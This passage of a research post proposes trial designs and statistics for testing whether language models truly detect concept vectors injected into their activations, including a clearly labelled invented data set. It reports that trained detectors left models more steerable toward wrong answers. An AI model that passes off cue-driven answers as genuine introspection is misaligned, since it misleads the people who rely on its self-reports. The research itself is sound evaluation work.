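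A simple mechanism can do this job. If the usual variation between states has covariance Σ, the best linear detector for a vector v at strength α has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

An injection is easy to detect if it is strong or if it points in a direction along which the model's internal states rarely vary. In Gemma, researchers found that the changes caused by different concepts turn toward one shared direction, with the cosine rising from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. A fixed linear formula with a constant term predicted the final change from the injected vector. When they added this predicted change at layer 41, skipping the layers between, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a real injection. Adding the raw concept vector at layer 41 instead gave 0.326. For "anger", the change raised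 the score of "Yes" and lowered that of "No".

By the standards Singh and colleagues propose, the trained models' detection looks more like a signal tied to an answer than a representation of the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues would expect such a representation to generalise across relevant kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model to use it, for example to hedge or correct an answer. The trained models did not use their detection this way. When the researchers injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma-2-9B gave the targeted wrong answer 39.6% of the time after training, up from 14.1% before. The other four models tested also became easier to steer. This is weak evidence about introspection in general, because the models were not trained to act on what they detected, and before training they partly avoided the wrong answers by producing gibberish.

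### High norm without injection, and injection without high norm

Their last standard is that an experimenter should be able to separate what a state is supposed to represent from the cue that triggers it. For a detector that might respond to norm, they suggest testing cases with high norm but no intervention, and cases with an intervention but without high norm.

The second case is easy to build. After adding the vector, the experimenter shrinks the result to the original length:

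$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert}$$

In the toy example from the first section, the injection lengthened the state from 2.2 to 3.7. Scaling the result back to length 2.2 gives about (1.9, −0.6, 1.0), which still points toward sushi. A rule that flags any state longer than 3 would miss this injection.

The first case has to come from ordinary text, because artificially lengthening a state would itself be an intervention. The experimenter would search many prompts for tokens whose states are naturally as long as the injected ones.

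| | Normal length | High length |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Both say no | Length rule says yes, injection detector says no |
| Injection | Length rule says no, injection detector says yes | Both say yes |

The usual experiment risks filling only the top left and bottom right cells, where the cue and the injection agree. The same table works for other cues. For the trained Gemma, the cue is a push along particular directions, so the missing case is a text that produces this push without an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used text to suggest one concept while they injected another. The model named the injected concept 70% of the time and never named the wrong one, so the errors caused by the competing text were mostly missed injections. They report no trials with the suggestive text alone. Such trials would show whether their detector mistakes a strongly worded prompt for an injection,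 as untrained models do.

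## A trial plan that separates the explanations

One experiment can include trials with manipulated text alone, like those Singh and colleagues ran, and trials that combine such text with an injection. It crosses two kinds of text with three states of the activations. Several explanations for a correct yes predict the same result on any single kind of trial, but they predict different patterns across all of them.

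### The trials

Each trial is a separate conversation with three steps:

1. The experimenter explains that they sometimes add a concept to the model's activations, sometimes write a sentence meant to push the model toward a concept, sometimes do both and sometimes do neither.
2. The model reads a short passage. In the manipulated version, a sentence such as "You are obsessed with sushi" takes the place of an ordinary sentence of the same length. Any vector acts only on this passage.
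3. The experimenter switches the vector off and asks one question.

The explanation comes first, unlike in the test by Singh and colleagues, so that the model has a description of manipulated prompts before it receives one. Both passages are the same length because even meaningless extra text can raise detection, as vgel found with filler.

In each trial, the activations are left untouched or receive either a concept vector or a sham vector. The shams are random vectors. Half match the concept vector in length, and half match it in how much they damage the output. When the text is also manipulated, the concept vector represents either the same concept as the sentence or a different one. This makes seven kinds of trial.

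The experimenter puts three questions to separate copies of each conversation, so that no answer can influence the next:

- The yes-or-no question is whether the experimenter added a concept to the model's activations.
- The source question offers "nothing", "the text", "the activations" and "both", in shuffled order. Singh and colleagues also shuffled their options, but they had no need for "both".
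- The naming question is which concept the experimenter added.

An eighth kind of trial repeats the injection but replaces the yes-or-no question with a false question. The false question should follow the same explanation as the original, concern injected thoughts, and start from the same logit gap between yes and no. The question about a cow in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* meets the first two requirements but probably not the third.

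Before the main run, the experimenter adjusts the sentences and the injection strength until the model rates both as equally unusual. Otherwise, the model could tell them apart by how unusual each seems. The search for a layer should also exclude the first few layers, where injecting a vector has nearly the same effect as changing the wording. To check that the model can recognise manipulated text, the experimenter gives an unaltered copy the same passages and asks it to identify which ones push a topic. This check is similar to Ferrara's use of a text-only observer.

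### What each explanation predicts

The first table shows how often the model should say yes, compared with trials with no manipulation. "Prompt reading" means that the model treats an odd sentence as an injection, without using its activations.

| Text | Activations | Guessing | Affirmative bias | Prompt reading | Generic anomaly detection | Detection specific to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
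| Neutral | Untouched | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Neutral | Sham | Same | More | Same | More | More, or same if only concepts count |
| Neutral | Concept | Same | More | Same | More | More |
| Manipulated | Untouched | Same | Same | More | More | Same |
| Manipulated | Sham | Same | More | More | More | More, or same if only concepts count |
| Manipulated | Same concept | Same | More | More | More | More |
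| Manipulated | Different concept | Same | More | More | More | More |
| Neutral | Concept, false question | Same | More | Same | Same | Same |

The usual injected-thought test consists of the first and third rows. It can rule out guessing and prompt reading, but the other three explanations all predict more yeses in the third row. Trials with manipulated text and untouched activations separate generic anomaly detection from activation-specific detection, but they don't separate activation-specific detection from affirmative bias. If the detector also responds to shams, activation-specific detection and affirmative bias predict the same results on all seven kinds of trial, and only the false question separates them.

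When the experimenter manipulates both the text and the activations, the yes-or-no question does little to separate the explanations, because all of them except guessing predict more yeses. These trials therefore need the source question. The next table adds elimination, in which the model attributes the manipulation to the text if the text contains a suspicious sentence, and to the activations otherwise. The table omits guessing and affirmative bias because none of the four answers is a yes and neither explanation favours any one answer.

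| Text | Activations | Prompt reading | Generic anomaly detection | Elimination | Detection specific to activations, plus reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Concept | Nothing | A fixed mix of sources | The activations | The activations |
| Manipulated | Untouched | The text | The same mix | The text | The text |
| Manipulated | Same concept | The text | The same mix | The text | Both |
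| Manipulated | Different concept | The text | The same mix | The text, or both if the model notices a clash | Both |

Elimination and real detection give the same answers in the first two rows, which are the interventions Singh and colleagues used. The third row separates them, but a failure there is hard to interpret. If the sentence has already activated the concept of sushi, adding a sushi vector may change too little to detect. A different concept should be easier to detect, but the model might then succeed by comparing the topic of the text with whatever else is active.

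This plan cannot rule out one alternative explanation. A model could estimate how much a sentence should disturb it and attribute any extra disturbance to an injection. It would then answer "both" on the right trials without detecting anything about where the extra disturbance came from. No set of answers can exclude this, so an experimenter would have to look for the mechanism inside the network.

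### An invented data set

All the figures in this subsection are invented. An imaginary model completes 400 trials of each kind, four for each of 100 concepts. The table shows the number of "yes" answers, followed by the answers to the source question. About 5% of the replies with a vector applied are unusable for either question.

| Invented trials | Yes | Nothing | Text | Activations | Both | Unusable |
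|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, untouched | 20 | 360 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Neutral text, sham | 120 | 248 | 48 | 72 | 12 | 20 |
| Neutral text, concept | 280 | 80 | 112 | 168 | 20 | 20 |
| Manipulated text, untouched | 220 | 140 | 132 | 108 | 20 | 0 |
| Manipulated text, sham | 236 | 112 | 140 | 104 | 24 | 20 |
| Manipulated text, same concept | 240 | 92 | 168 | 96 | 24 | 20 |
| Manipulated text, different concept | 288 | 60 | 150 | 120 | 50 | 20 |

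An experimenter who ran only the usual two kinds of trial would see 280 correct yeses and 380 correct noes in 800 trials. That is 82.5% accuracy. The hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate 5%, so detection is strong:

$$d' = z(0.70) - z(0.05) = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17$$

Suppose that the false question gets 20 yeses in 400 trials without an injection and 48 in 400 trials with one. Injection then raises the z-score of its yes rate by z(0.12) − z(0.05) = 0.47. Because both questions start at 5%, the experimenter can subtract this shift from the other question's shift, which leaves 1.70 for detection. The subtraction would mean little if the questions started at different rates.

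The sham has a d′ of 1.12, about half that of the concept injection, so the disturbance explains only part of the result. The manipulated text is more damaging to the claim of introspection. It produces a yes on 55% of trials, although nobody intervened on the activations, and its d′ against the control trials is 1.77. The d′ between an injection and a manipulated sentence is only 0.40.

For source discrimination, the experimenter takes the trials with one intervention on which the model blamed one source. It blamed the activations in 168 of 280 such reports after an injection (60%) and in 108 of 240 after a manipulated sentence (45%):

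$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.45) = 0.253 + 0.126 = 0.38$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of report, the model would name the right source 57.5% of the time. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for this d′ would run from about 0.16 to 0.60. If answers about the same concept were similar enough to halve the effective sample, the interval would widen to about 0.07 to 0.69.

The trials with two interventions show what the remaining ability might be. When only the text is manipulated, the model mentions the activations, either alone or by answering "both", on 32% of trials. The rate is still 32% when a sham is added and 30% when the same concept is added. It rises only when a different concept is added, to 42.5%. The imaginary model seems to detect a mismatch between the text and the active concept, but not the addition of a vector.

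The baseline for identification is how often the model names the injected concept when the experimenter injects the same vectors but asks only for any word. Suppose the model names the concept on 60 of 400 trials (15%) when asked about injections, and on 48 of 400 (12%) when asked for any word. The three-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points even if the trials are independent, so these data don't show that asking about injections helped.

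Accuracy on the source question would also mislead. The imaginary model answers 660 of 1,200 correctly, or 55%, across the three kinds of trial that Singh and colleagues used. A second model that reads perfectly but never detects an injection would score higher, at 67%, because it would get every control and every manipulated sentence right and every injection wrong.

### How many control trials

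If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent control trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column below shows how low d′ could be for a model with a hit rate of exactly 20%.

| Control trials without a false alarm | True rate could be as high as | d′ could be as low as |
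|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 0.5 |
| 50 | about 6% | 0.7 |
| 100 | about 3% | 1.0 |
| 300 | about 1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 1.9 |

The first two rows correspond to the control trials in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, and the third to Lindsey's. Ferrara gives the same 3% bound for 100 trials without an error. Control trials need no vector and are easy to run, so a study of rare detections should include hundreds of them.

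They also have to differ from each other. A hundred samples from one prompt give a bound for that prompt only, and Gemma's false alarms on "Trial 30" show how small a change can affect the result. If the model always picks its most likely word, a hundred repetitions of one prompt amount to a single trial. It is better to vary the passage, the wording and the trial number. For one-word answers, the experimenter can read the probability of "yes" directly, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, and use the saved effort to test more prompts.

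### Concepts count for more than trials

In Singh and colleagues' two-answer test of Gemma-3-27B, the average detection rate was 10.9%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points between concepts. The test had 8,000 injection trials, 250 for each of 32 concepts. Treating these trials as independent gives a standard error of 0.35 points. But to generalize to other concepts, the standard error has to account for the choice of these 32, which makes it 24.2/√32, or 4.3 points, about twelve times as large.

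The usual correction for clustered data shows where the information went. With n trials in all, m trials per concept and a correlation ρ between trials that share a concept, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Gemma's figures imply a ρ of about 0.6, so the 8,000 trials give about as much information as 53 independent ones. Another thousand repetitions per concept would hardly improve the estimate, but doubling the number of concepts would nearly double the effective sample.

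To get intervals, the experimenter can draw concepts at random with replacement, keep all the trials of each drawn concept together, recompute d′, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Ferrara resamples benchmark questions in the same way. In Ferrara's simulations, the expected width of the interval for d′ fell from 2.9 with 8 questions to 1.2 with 32, 0.6 with 128 and 0.5 with 256. These widths are based on the variation in a small pilot study and may not apply to concepts, but they suggest that 32 concepts are too few to measure a source discrimination of 0.4.

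When the text and the vector carry different concepts, each concept should appear in the text as often as in the vector, so that a few easily noticed words can't favour one source.

### Choosing the settings

Choosing the best of many settings can more than double the measured detection rate. If a model detects 5% of injections at every one of 50 combinations of layer and strength, and each combination is tested with 50 trials, the best combination would show about 13% on average, assuming independent results.

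The experimenter should choose settings on one set of concepts and report results on another, as *Did I See It or Think It?* did. The same rule should cover everything else the experimenter tunes, including the manipulating sentences, the false question and the instructions to the judge. Before using the test concepts, the experimenter should also write down which result would count against each explanation.

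### Replies that make no sense

Strong injections produce garbled replies, and excluding those replies can make a bad setting look like the best one. Suppose that, at a higher strength, only 100 of the imaginary model's replies to 400 injections are usable, and 80 of those are "yes". The detection rate among usable replies rises from 74% to 80%, but the number of detections falls from 280 to 80.

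This problem can affect published studies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* accepted injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent at the worst layer. A rate at that layer could therefore be based on only one in twenty trials.

Counting unusable replies as "no" can also distort d′. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same answer in every usable pair of trials, so its d′ was zero. When Ferrara counted the unusable replies as "no", d′ rose to 0.83 because one kind of trial had more of them than the other. The results should include the shares of yes, no and unusable replies for each kind of trial, and d′ calculated both with unusable replies excluded and with them counted as "no". If the two values lead to different conclusions, the data don't settle the question.

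Raw counts also help show when d′ overstates detection. For one kind of intervention, Ferrara found a d′ of 0.23, which looks like weak detection, but the probability of ranking an intervention trial above a control trial was only 50.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The model hardly ever changed its answer, and in small samples the correction for rates of zero exaggerates small differences between rates.

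### Scoring by a judge model

Free replies need a judge, unlike replies limited to a number or a fixed word, and the judge should be given as little information as possible. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* gave its judge the injected concept together with the reply, then asked for verdicts on coherence, detection and naming at once. A judge told that the answer was "bread" may count a vague sentence about warmth as a detection.

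Judging in two steps avoids this. In the first, the judge sees only the reply and records whether it makes sense, whether it claims an injection, and which word it names. In the second, the judge compares that word with a target. Half of the comparisons should use a wrong target, and control trials should get a target too, so that the judge can't tell which trials had an injection.

The trial needs a definition of "correct" before it starts. *Did I See It or Think It?* used a judge to sort answers into "same", "related" and "unrelated", and counted only "same" as correct. One of the researchers then labelled 307 pairs of concept and answer without seeing the automatic scores. The table shows agreement with those labels as κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

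| Scoring method | κ |
|---|---|
| Exact word | 0.92 |
| First judge model | 0.95 |
| Second judge model, from another family | 0.93 |
| Similarity of word embeddings | 0.65 |

The similarity measure accepted associations such as "loyalty" for a dog, and only 64% of the answers it accepted were right by the human labels. Exact matching was too strict and rejected "cacti" for "cactus". Reporting exact matches alongside one strict judge would address both problems. The human labels came from only one person, though, and a second labeller would help make the comparison of judges more reliable.

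### What to tell the model about the odds

The stated share of injection trials changes how readily the model should say yes. If evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, an observer who wants to be right as often as possible, and who believes that a share π of trials contain an injection, should set the criterion at

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

An observer with a d′ of 1.5 that expects an injection on half of the trials has a c of 0 and gets 77% hits and 23% false alarms. If it expects an injection on one in five trials, c rises to 0.92 and the rates fall to 43% and 5%, even though its ability to detect injections is the same.

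The odds stated in a prompt affect how often models report injections. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, adding the sentence "Most trials are control trials with no injection" cut Gemma's reports of injections from 44.7% to 26.0%. Hit rates from studies that state different odds are therefore not directly comparable.

The prompt should state the true share of trials with an added concept, which is three in seven if all seven kinds of trial are equally common and shams don't count as added concepts. It would be better to run several blocks with different true shares and state the share for each. If the model's sensitivity is real and the usual assumptions hold, the hit and false alarm rates should rise and fall together as the stated share changes, while d′ stays about the same. If d′ changes with the stated share, that would show that a single d′ doesn't describe the model's sensitivity.

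### When to stop the injection

The plan stops the vector before the question. If the vector is still active while the model reads the question, it may distort the question, and the model then answers something slightly different from what the experimenter asked. Ferrara calls this problem probe-encoding perturbation. Stopping early, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, also keeps the vector from pushing words directly into the reply.

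Qwen3-235B named concepts less often when the vector stopped at the end of the prompt, so a low naming score under this plan isn't comparable with scores from studies that steer throughout. The starting point also matters. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that Gemma claimed to see the concept in a gray image on 22.7% of trials when the injection began at the answer, but on only 6.0% when it began about 60 tokens earlier, before the question.

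A smaller set of trials should therefore keep the vector on through the reply and change nothing else. If the model says yes only in those trials, its yes answers depend on the vector acting on the question or the reply, and stopping the vector early has removed the effect that the earlier studies measured.
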